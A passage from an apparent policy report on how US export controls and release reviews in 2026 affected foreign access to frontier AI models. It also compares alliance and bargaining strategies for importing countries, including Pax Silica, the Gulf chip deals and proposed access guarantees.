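One possible reply is that access would let a foreign laboratory extract the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which the laboratory sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

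The government's best argument concerns the models' answers rather than access to the models. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's output could meet that definition. If Fable gave a user in Moscow working code for an attack, controlled information would have crossed the border much as if an engineer had emailed it. The government could add that only a complete ban would be safe, because Anthropic could neither identify that user nor guarantee that its filters would catch the request. The same reasoning would help the government justify including Canadians in the ban, since a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto.

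But Lutnick placed controls on the models themselves. He did not name the dangerous outputs or the items they would help to make, and BIS has said that only potential access to technology is not a release. Most of Fable's output also has nothing to do with cyberattacks. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because weights are much easier to describe as technology than a model's answers are. For ordinary customers, the order probably went further than the existing rules allow.

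This should give importing countries little comfort, because most of the objections are to how the government acted, and a better-drafted rule would meet them. Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could also publish a control with technical thresholds that applies to every developer. Such a rule would be more predictable than a private letter on a Friday evening, but foreign users could still lose a model under it.

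### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The first customer to test these arguments in court was Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to its platform. It also argued that the model counts as informational material, which American sanctions law protects from such bans. Legion called the harm "existential", although it could have had Fable 5 for at most three days before losing access.

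Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The government therefore never had to defend its reading of the law before a judge, and the next customer to sue will have no ruling to rely on. A ban that lasts less than three weeks is likely to be over before a court can rule on it. A longer ban would give judges time, but the export statute's exemption from ordinary judicial review would still be an obstacle.

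Allied governments had no recognised role in the decision either. No rule entitled Britain or Canada even to be informed. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. An ally that wanted to object would normally go to the State Department, which had no guaranteed say.

### Reactions abroad

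The order came just before the summit of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, in Evian, France. On 17 June, President Trump met there with other G7 members, partner countries and the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Politicians outside government were among the bluntest critics. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president in 2027, described the order as a wake-up call and said that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. Bracy collects these reactions in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Several European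 lawmakers used the phrase "kill switch".

Europe and Canada had begun looking for alternatives before the order. The European Commission had proposed measures on chips, cloud computing and AI earlier in June, and Canada had just published a national AI strategy that promised new alliances and a choice of AI tools. Officials must have been working on both long before Anthropic received its letter. The order gave supporters of these plans a vivid example to cite. A later section discusses whether allied protests helped to bring the models back.

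### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI, which had seen what happened to Anthropic, complied without an order. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No foreign customer lost a model it was already using, and Americans outside the group also had to wait.

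By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies and organisations got the newest models early, according to the two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both statements can be true if officials choose the early users and the developer formally decides whether to release the model. For a company left off the list, though, this would have almost the same effect as the government withholding approval.

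De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations had this early access by August and that the government had published no criteria for joining them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies as eager to get in but unsure how. A bank in Madrid also cannot look up whether foreign organisations are eligible.

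The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It planned to give the details only to participating companies. Axios reported the next day that American allies did not know what was in it either. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

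De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some testing has to stay secret, but argues that the government could still publish what triggers a review, how long it may last and what happens when the time runs out. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length and classified assessment methods. Published time limits would also help importing countries, since a health ministry can plan around a 30-day delay much more easily than one of unknown length.

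Later federal measures have dealt with problems other than foreign access. The president's AI task force has met six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and set a deadline for external auditing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Audits may make the models safer, but they don't directly affect who abroad may use them.

### Testing by foreign governments

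Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill to test models before release, because Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not binding. In September the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Officials wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. One official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

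Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only a set of American organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. Lutnick had lifted the June controls almost three months earlier, but foreign partners still could not use the newest Mythos model, and this time there was no public export order.

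The administration then changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. This let Britain resume early testing but did not entitle British companies to use the models. Two days later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unsettled whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has permission under a reported decision that the administration could just as easily reverse. A testing institute in Japan or Canada cannot tell from that decision whether it has permission too.

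### An exception or the start of a pattern

| Restriction | How the government imposed it | Who went without | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export order | Everyone | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Export order | Everyone at first, then all but selected American organisations | Two weeks for the first American users, longer for foreign partners |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to OpenAI | Everyone except vetted partners | 12 days |
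| New models for Britain's AI Security Institute | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic | The institute | Reversed about two and a half weeks after it became public |

Several facts suggest the June order was exceptional. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. A senior White House official described the controls as a last resort after hours of failed talks. Rozenshtein reported at the time that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models of comparable ability. No second order of this kind has become public.

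The case for a pattern rests on later events. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order, the delay to GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. "Licensing" is a strong word, since a developer could in theory refuse to join the process, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" and can restrict a model whose developer ignores the June framework. Developers therefore have little reason to risk refusing.

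Sudden recalls of models already in use have so far been rare, but the US government is now routinely involved in the release of new ones. Importing countries are therefore more likely to get the strongest models late than to lose them suddenly. A delay can still leave them more exposed to attack. American banks and power companies with early access to a model like Mythos can find and repair flaws in their systems while their foreign counterparts wait, and attackers will target whoever still has the flaws.

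The lack of a second order is also less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and a government seldom needs to issue orders when companies do what it asks. Lutnick can still use the power he used in June, and no court has ruled that he lacks it.

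## The case for joining a producing country's partnership

The US government now helps decide who gets the newest American models and when, so an importing country may benefit from becoming its partner. This strategy, called alignment, means committing to one producing country's technology and asking for access in return. A country can join a partner framework, which a producing country leads and others may join on stated terms, or negotiate its own deal, as the Gulf states have done.

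### Why supporters recommend it

Supporters argue first that no importing government can match the spending of the largest American companies. A country that tries may pay for a model that is out of date when it is released, and then buy the American one anyway. Chatham House, which presents alignment as one of four options for middle powers, argues that alignment brings the most advanced technology quickly and spares a country from managing several vendors. It thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats, little technical capacity or a strong existing relationship with one of the two powers.

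Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, Washington's main partner framework, makes a related argument about waste. He said, in remarks quoted by Brussels Report, that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to duplicate each other's investments, and he proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead. A dozen national models that all trail the frontier are indeed poor value while every country can use frontier models, but they look better as backups if that access closes.

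Partners also hope to get chips and models before other countries do. Advanced chips are scarce, and the US government must license many exports of them. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and according to Chatham House it used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to negotiate large concessions, including access to advanced models. Early access would matter even more for a model as useful in cyber defence as Mythos. Joining a framework might help a country's companies get onto the list of "trusted partners" for such models, although the US government has published no rule connecting the two.

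Finally, supporters expect partnership to give the producer more to lose from a cut-off. If an Emirati fund is paying for data centres in Texas, an order that ruins relations with Abu Dhabi also puts American projects at risk. Cutting off one partner would make partnership less attractive to other countries. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a sympathetic assessment from the think tank ORF America, Bean warns that the initiative will fail to keep countries away from Chinese and Russian technology unless partners see clear benefits. The producer can still cut partners off, as the US government did in June 2026, when it cut off Pax Silica's founding members along with everyone else.

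### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, the official text published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), lists seven signatories: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 as the eighth and ninth, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* differs from the official text by including the Netherlands and the UAE among the signatories at the launch.

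India followed in February 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, during the second Pax Silica summit (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The next day, Helberg told the Indian news agency IANS that the partnership had 24 members (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). A timeline from the American think tank ITIF lists 25 signatories by August (*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and lists the absence of Canada and Mexico among the common criticisms of the initiative.

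The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. In the Government of Lithuania's copy, signatories encourage partnerships on every layer of the supply chain, including "frontier foundation models". They support cooperation in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology, and "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. This is weaker than an access guarantee, which is a promise to keep supplying AI, or to give notice and help if supply stops. The declaration does not define who counts as trusted, and it has no rules on voting, admitting new members or leaving.

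The June summit also produced a separate and even broader text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It supports "pro-innovation" regulation, cross-border investment and wider access to computing power. Signatories will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the full set of chips, data centres, models and applications. Thirty-five countries and regions signed, according to the ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Bahrain signed without having joined Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

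A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) cites the State Department's release for this list. The EU and the Philippines, both members of Pax Silica, are not on the list.

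Under the new declaration, members should protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, components and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national rules in both areas and proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. A working group might give a member standing to be consulted, but it gives no vote over an American export decision.

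So far the projects have been modest. Helberg told IANS about a $50 million package for an AI system to check cargo in Panama, an advanced manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an industrial zone in the Philippines. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records that any of that money had been spent, or even that Congress had appropriated it. A single cluster of 100,000 processors costs at least 12 times as much as the planned fund. These projects may strengthen the supply chain over time, but none gives a member a frontier model.

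Hosting a zone can also be unpopular. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the proposed zone, which would cover about 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government may still think the partnership worthwhile. According to Asia Society, Southeast Asian governments treat membership partly as a bet on being seen to side with Washington. In a regional survey it cites, 76.8 per cent of Philippine respondents would choose the United States over China if they had to pick. The Philippines relies on American military protection, so AI may be a small part of what it hopes to get from the partnership.

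### The American AI Exports Program and WAICO

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications to sell abroad. The Commerce Department chooses among them after consulting other agencies, and the chosen packages can get government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. Foreign governments take part as customers. A buyer may therefore get a cheaper system or better financing, but the package must still comply with American export controls, the rules that stopped Fable. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as the "front-end" of the wider effort to promote American AI technology abroad.

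China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested basing it there. Chinese officials presented it as a way to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries, and left interested governments to work out its rules. By October 2026 the Associated Press was describing many countries as stuck between two rival blocs, in a report that Daily Sabah published as *Countries caught between US, China-led AI blocs* (2026). China's official Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calls the American grouping "an exclusive small circle".

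The American and Chinese offers differ partly because the two countries distribute their models differently. Kenya can already download the weights of many strong Chinese models without joining WAICO, so membership would add little to its access to them. The best American models are mostly available only as hosted services, which makes a partner's relations with Washington more important. A country might still join WAICO for training, help in building data centres or a part in writing its rules. The Pax Silica Declaration does not forbid its signatories from joining WAICO as well.

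| | Pax Silica Declaration | June 2026 AI statement | San Francisco Declaration | American AI Exports Program | WAICO, as China proposed it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | No stated criteria; the US leads the expansion | Members and some non-members | Ten Pax Silica members signed | Groups of companies; foreign governments are customers | Interested countries |
| Who drafted it | US-led; later members signed an existing text | Issued by the US State Department | Signed at a meeting the US convened | The White House | China made the proposal |
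| How decisions are made | No voting rule | No decision-making body | Five working groups proposed | Commerce Department chooses packages | Left to negotiation |
| What members must do | Cooperate on supply chains and enforcement | Support pro-innovation regulation | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | Comply with US export controls | Left to negotiation |
| Is access promised? | Members "will endeavor" to provide it | Only an intention to widen it | Describes access as important | Financing, but no guarantee of supply | A general aim |
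| How a member leaves | No exit clause; not binding | No exit clause; not binding | By ceasing to take part; not a treaty | Under each sales contract | Left to negotiation |

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

None of these frameworks specifies how many chips a country can expect, but an earlier American scheme did. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and set different terms for three groups of countries. *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding, summarises the rule.

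Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, made up the top tier. Companies based there could import any number of chips under a licence exception if they certified that they would not pass them on to prohibited users. The US government would normally refuse exports to the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

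Most of the world fell in between. Each of these countries had a 2025 to 2027 allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That comes to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard data centre processor at the time. Small orders had a separate exception, and a government could double its country's allocation by giving assurances to the US government. Companies from the top tier could get permission to build data centres in these countries, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of them.

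The rule also required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies based outside the top tier would normally be refused one. It did not target ordinary hosted access, so a bank in Warsaw could have kept using an American model over the internet, but the model's developer would have found it hard to license the weights to a Polish company.

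The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most of it took effect. The rule's one real attraction for an importing country was that its terms were public, so a government could see what it would get in return for assurances and compare its terms with its neighbours'. But Washington drew up the tiers alone, and it placed 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the top one. A place in the top tier also did not carry over to Pax Silica. Canada had one and is not a member now, while Israel and Singapore were left out of the top tier and became founding members 11 months later.

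### What the Gulf states accepted

The UAE did much better by negotiating alone than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation would have allowed. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building a data centre called Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Based on estimates of the power large clusters need, a gigawatt would run roughly 550,000 to 770,000 processors, more than ten times the basic allocation.

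In return, the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to stop American technology from reaching unauthorised users. It also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. American companies will run much of the new computing capacity in the UAE.

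The agreement did not remove the need for export licences. In November 2025, six months after the agreement was announced, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department attached security and reporting requirements to both approvals but did not spell them out in its announcement. This makes it hard for another government to judge how much the Saudis gave up, or to ask for the same terms.

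In February 2026 G42 proposed replacing periodic audits with a system that would give continuous, verifiable information on where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News reports that G42 pitched the system as a blueprint for other Pax Silica members. Such monitoring could speed up licences by reassuring officials who fear that chips will end up in China. It would also give the US government detailed information about a partner's computing power, which would help it target any later restrictions.

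Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", and the size of the project supports that. But the UAE had money, energy and a useful location to offer in return. Ghana could accept the same conditions and still not get a gigawatt data centre, because it could not pay for one.

### Duties without security of supply

Critics of alignment object that junior partners take on duties while the producer can still stop supplying them. The Gulf agreements show this imbalance best. The UAE has to track chips, keep out Chinese equipment and invest abroad for as long as it wants American technology, but the US government can refuse the next licence. Chatham House acknowledges that an aligned country may also have to adopt its partner's standards and regulations even when it would prefer others. The country may lose access to the rival bloc's technology as well. The AI statement's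 support for "pro-innovation" rules is too vague to stop a signatory from passing a strict AI law, but American officials could cite it when they lobby against one.

The objection is weaker against Pax Silica itself, because its declarations require little of members and offer them little in return. A country can sign, send officials to the working groups and wait to see what comes of them. The risk is that members' duties will become stricter before the promises made to them become firmer. The founding declaration mentioned cooperation on enforcing rules that protect technology. Eleven months later, the San Francisco Declaration defined the technology and infrastructure to protect and called for stronger enforcement, but the wording on access had barely changed.

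India has come closest to getting a promise of continued access. S. Krishnan, the senior official in its IT ministry, said at the June summit that the Americans had given "an understanding" that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (South Asian Herald, 2026). Fable was still unavailable to Indian users at the time. The understanding also covers only technology that a country already has. Most American restrictions since then have delayed new models, and an assurance about existing access would not shorten those delays.

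Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout* reports that the two governments have been discussing a more definite arrangement, a secure and predictable framework for sharing frontier models such as Claude. If the framework sets out how India qualifies for new models and how long a security review may take, it would be more useful to Indian companies than the Pax Silica declarations.

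Chatham House answers the objection by recommending "informed dependence". It accepts that an aligned country will depend on its partner, and advises the country to get the terms in writing, preferably in a bilateral agreement that covers mutual obligations, access guarantees, control of data and the conditions for suspending the arrangement. It also advises the country to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and preserve its ability to leave. The country should use its location, market or energy to win concessions when it aligns, before it has given away what the partner wants.

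The advice on timing is good, and it is a reason not to join early in the hope of negotiating later. The advice on written terms is harder to act on. The United States reserves the right to suspend even its weapons sales to allies, so it is unlikely to give up the right to suspend access to a model it considers dangerous. A partner could more realistically ask for advance notice when security allows, a time limit on any suspension, and continued service for hospitals while officials examine the risk. Each of these terms would have helped foreign users in June, and the US government could still have acted in an emergency.

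Small countries have little to offer in exchange for even those terms. They still give up little by signing a general declaration, and may gain contacts and perhaps some of the project money. Exclusive commitments, such as removing a rival's equipment or letting a foreign government monitor a national data centre, are hard to reverse. A government that makes them without a written promise of supply is relying on the goodwill of its partner's current and future administrations.

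## The case for bargaining over supply

An importing country can also buy frontier AI the way it buys natural gas, from several sellers and on long contracts, while holding something the sellers need. Supporters of this approach accept dependence on foreign suppliers but want the importer to help set the terms. The country need not commit to one producing country's technology, although most of the deals supporters have in mind would be with American companies.

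### Buying AI like energy

Leicht makes the fullest version of this case in *Import Imperatives*. He argues that a country with good but not frontier models would be exposed. Its companies would lose business to better-equipped rivals wherever competition is tight. Its ministries might struggle to handle large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and its cyber defenders would face attackers using stolen models or ones stripped of their safeguards. He also thinks no middle power can catch up by building its own models, because American computing clusters are growing faster than anyone else plans to expand theirs.

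Leicht is also dissatisfied with how most countries import AI now. They rely on hosted access and subscriptions, on terms written by young companies that are still experimenting with prices and products. He would add a framework agreement above these contracts, between the importing government and a major developer. It would supply the government directly and set guarantees for local companies' own contracts. The country would then draw on data centres at home, capacity from large cloud companies, and models running in third countries such as Norway or the Gulf states. Leicht thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to this before it stalled.

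The layers are meant to protect against different kinds of bad behaviour by an exporter. It might act like a software vendor that raises prices and holds back its best version, so customers should build applications that can switch between models. It might act like OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and restrict supply because it would rather use its computing power for training or for customers at home. Spreading orders across several providers and countries limits that damage. Or it might act like Russia and cut off supply. Leicht thinks no affordable policy removes this last risk. He would keep secure computers for national security work and keep an allied developer such as Mistral in business as a shared fallback, even if its models trail the frontier.

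As Leicht acknowledges, the comparison with energy is limited, because AI is harder to stockpile than oil. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which gives them time to negotiate after a cut-off. A country cannot store answers to questions it has not asked yet. It can store a model's weights if the seller allows it, but the model becomes outdated and still needs computers to run on. An AI importer therefore has to rely more on what it can offer or withhold than an oil importer does.

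### What importing countries can offer or withhold

Some writers rate this bargaining power very highly. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, says that countries' leverage "can far exceed conventional measures of diplomatic weight". Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) think that Europe is not a "powerless bystander" in the contest over chips, because it has a large market and controls the most advanced lithography machines.

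*Challenges to Chokepoints*, a blog post by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, proposes a more sceptical test. Under this test, a country has real leverage only if it controls something the producing country cannot easily replace, would be hurt less than the producing country by withholding it, and could withstand retaliation for at least a while.

The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, about 70 a year, and no factory can print the most advanced chips in volume without them. The Dutch government could refuse export licences within days, but machines already installed would keep printing chips. ASML could do damage faster by withdrawing the engineers it keeps on site. The damage would fall first on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, neither of which hosts a frontier developer.

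The Netherlands would also suffer badly. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly Dutch and other European companies. The light source in its machines comes from San Diego, and a US rule on foreign products made with American technology lets the Commerce Department restrict ASML's sales. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their governments' talks in 2022–24 on selling older ASML machines to China. None of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not applying that rule. They mostly cited the value of the alliance, which protects the Dutch only while an American administration values it.

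This was one negotiation, and it concerned China rather than access to AI. Rising demand for chips makes ASML more important every year, but its monopoly may not last. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built an EUV prototype, though not yet a commercially viable one.

**Memory chips.** South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and the American company Micron is the third large supplier. Stopping memory exports would have an effect sooner than banning exports of lithography machines, because every new processor needs new memory, while a lithography machine lasts for years. But the South Korean government would have to order private companies to break lucrative contracts, and Micron would gain customers. South Korea also relies on chips for more than a fifth of its export revenue and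 on American troops to help defend it. It meets Dylan's first condition fairly well and the third poorly.

**Minerals.** China, which produces frontier AI itself, has the strongest position because it refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium. Among importing countries, Qatar supplies roughly a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo mine much of the world's copper. A government can stop exports almost overnight. Congo stopped exporting cobalt in February 2025 to raise the price, and lost months of export income while buyers used their stocks. Chipmakers need only small amounts of most of these materials and can outbid other buyers, so an embargo might hurt carmakers and hospitals long before it affected an AI developer.

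**Electricity and data-centre sites.** AI companies are short of power and land, which countries such as Norway, Canada, Brazil and the Gulf states have to spare. Leicht's *Cut Off* proposes that these countries give American companies cheap energy in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models.

Suppose Norway sold an American cloud company power for a one-gigawatt data centre at $20 per megawatt-hour below the market price. The discount would cost up to about $175 million a year. In return, Norwegian customers would get each new model when Americans did. A site that size costs nearly $40 billion, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, and the company could lose the electricity to run it if it broke its promise. If the US government forced the company to cut off Norwegian customers, the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the restriction.

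Such a site takes years to plan and build, so Norway would have to start well before it needed protection. Once it was running, Norway could cut the power in minutes, but would lose the income and any local services that ran there. Much of the $40 billion would have gone on processors, which the company could move if it found power elsewhere. The US government could also refuse licences for replacement chips. Even so, this is the most practical of the six sources for many countries, because the host benefits from the deal even if it never carries out the threat. Foreign sites may also become more attractive as Americans turn against local ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a US survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months.

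Industrial data could give importing countries some bargaining power. German machine builders, Japanese carmakers and Indian hospitals hold records that could be used to train models on how factories and clinics work. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on research and a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, gives India's data as an example of something the United States wants. Bargaining with this data is slow, since companies have to clean the records and agree on terms, and often the government does not own them. It is also hard to bargain with the same data twice, because a developer that has trained a model on a hospital's scans keeps the benefit even if relations later worsen. Licensing the data for one model at a time would preserve some bargaining power, while withholding it altogether would leave the country's own companies with less useful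 tools.

Brookings sees a related opportunity in AI for physical industries, especially regulated ones such as transport, health care and telecommunications, where buyers may care more about control than cost. American platforms are less entrenched in these industries, although China is already strong in robotics. This would give importing countries something to sell over many years, but little leverage in the short term.

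**Market size.** The EU, India and Japan are large customers. A regulator can close a market in days, as Italy did with ChatGPT, but local companies then lose their tools at once. Leicht argues that buyers also have less leverage in AI than in ordinary software. Microsoft could serve another thousand Office users at almost no cost, so it wanted every market. But another thousand heavy users of a frontier model take up processors that other customers also want. While computing power is scarce, a developer shut out of Spain can sell some of that capacity in Texas. Buyers would have more leverage if the industry built too many data centres, or if an indebted developer needed their money to survive.

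Most of these threats lose value once a country carries them out. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers then look for alternatives. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological chokepoints* treats control of a chokepoint as a deterrent to be preserved while others are exposed to it. *The Chokepoint Trap*, published in November 2026 by Farrell, Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan, also warns that the search for economic security could end in "geopolitical calamity". If the Netherlands, South Korea and Qatar all prepared to cut off the AI supply chain, the United States would have more reason to seek other suppliers than to trust them.

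Winter-Levy (2026) and two Carnegie colleagues argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that chokepoints are worth having in almost every future. They expect chokepoints to matter most if AI advances quickly and the best models pull far ahead of cheap ones, because the US government would then have the means and motive to ration access. Countries without a chokepoint would also be worst off in that case. Nepal, for example, can offer hydropower but little that a developer could not find elsewhere.

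### What an access guarantee would contain

Woodward and Rogoyski want importing countries to bargain for "standing assurances" with whatever leverage they have. These would include published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. They also recommend enforceable guarantees of continued service and rights to buy a fallback. In its summary of their paper, the University of Surrey says that governments should negotiate these guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Leicht prefers to start with the companies. A good agreement needs both governments and companies, because a developer decides prices, versions and capacity but not export controls.

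| Term | What it could say | Who can promise it |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Which dangerous abilities justify a restriction, and who assesses them | Producing government |
| Notice | A normal minimum period, with a short emergency procedure | Producing government, then the developer |
| Exemptions for allies | Named hospitals, power companies and cyber agencies keep access | Producing government; the developer checks identities |
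| Transition help | An older model stays available, and engineers help customers move | Developer |
| Remedy | Refunds, compensation and an independent arbitrator | Both |
| Local copy | The weights sit in a secure facility in the importing country | Developer, with an export licence if required |

A developer cannot give its customers much more warning than it gets itself. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A government that believes a model is helping attackers will not agree to wait a month before suspending it. It might agree that an emergency suspension expires after, say, 14 days unless officials give allied governments their reasons. Fable's suspension lasted 19 days, so under such a rule officials would have had to explain it by day 14 or let it expire.

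Exemptions for allies are the most realistic request, because American officials have already discussed the idea. G7 leaders considered giving "trusted partners" access to the strongest American models at their June summit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues that Australia's immediate priority should be influencing how the US shares models with its allies. However, exemptions need identity checks, which would also make it easier to enforce a ban that applies only to foreigners.

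An access list offers little protection unless the access is guaranteed. Winter-Levy and his colleagues point out that Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, and that the June order cut them all off less than two weeks later.

Remedies are the hardest part to enforce, as the gas trade shows. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, stopped supplying the German utility Uniper in 2022. Two years later an arbitration tribunal awarded Uniper more than €13 billion, which it had little prospect of collecting. The Austrian company OMV won a €230 million award in November 2024 and recovered it by deducting it from its bills for gas it was still buying. Gazprom then stopped those deliveries. An AI importer would do best with a remedy it can carry out itself, such as withholding payments or suspending a data centre's energy discount,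 though it should expect the supplier to respond.

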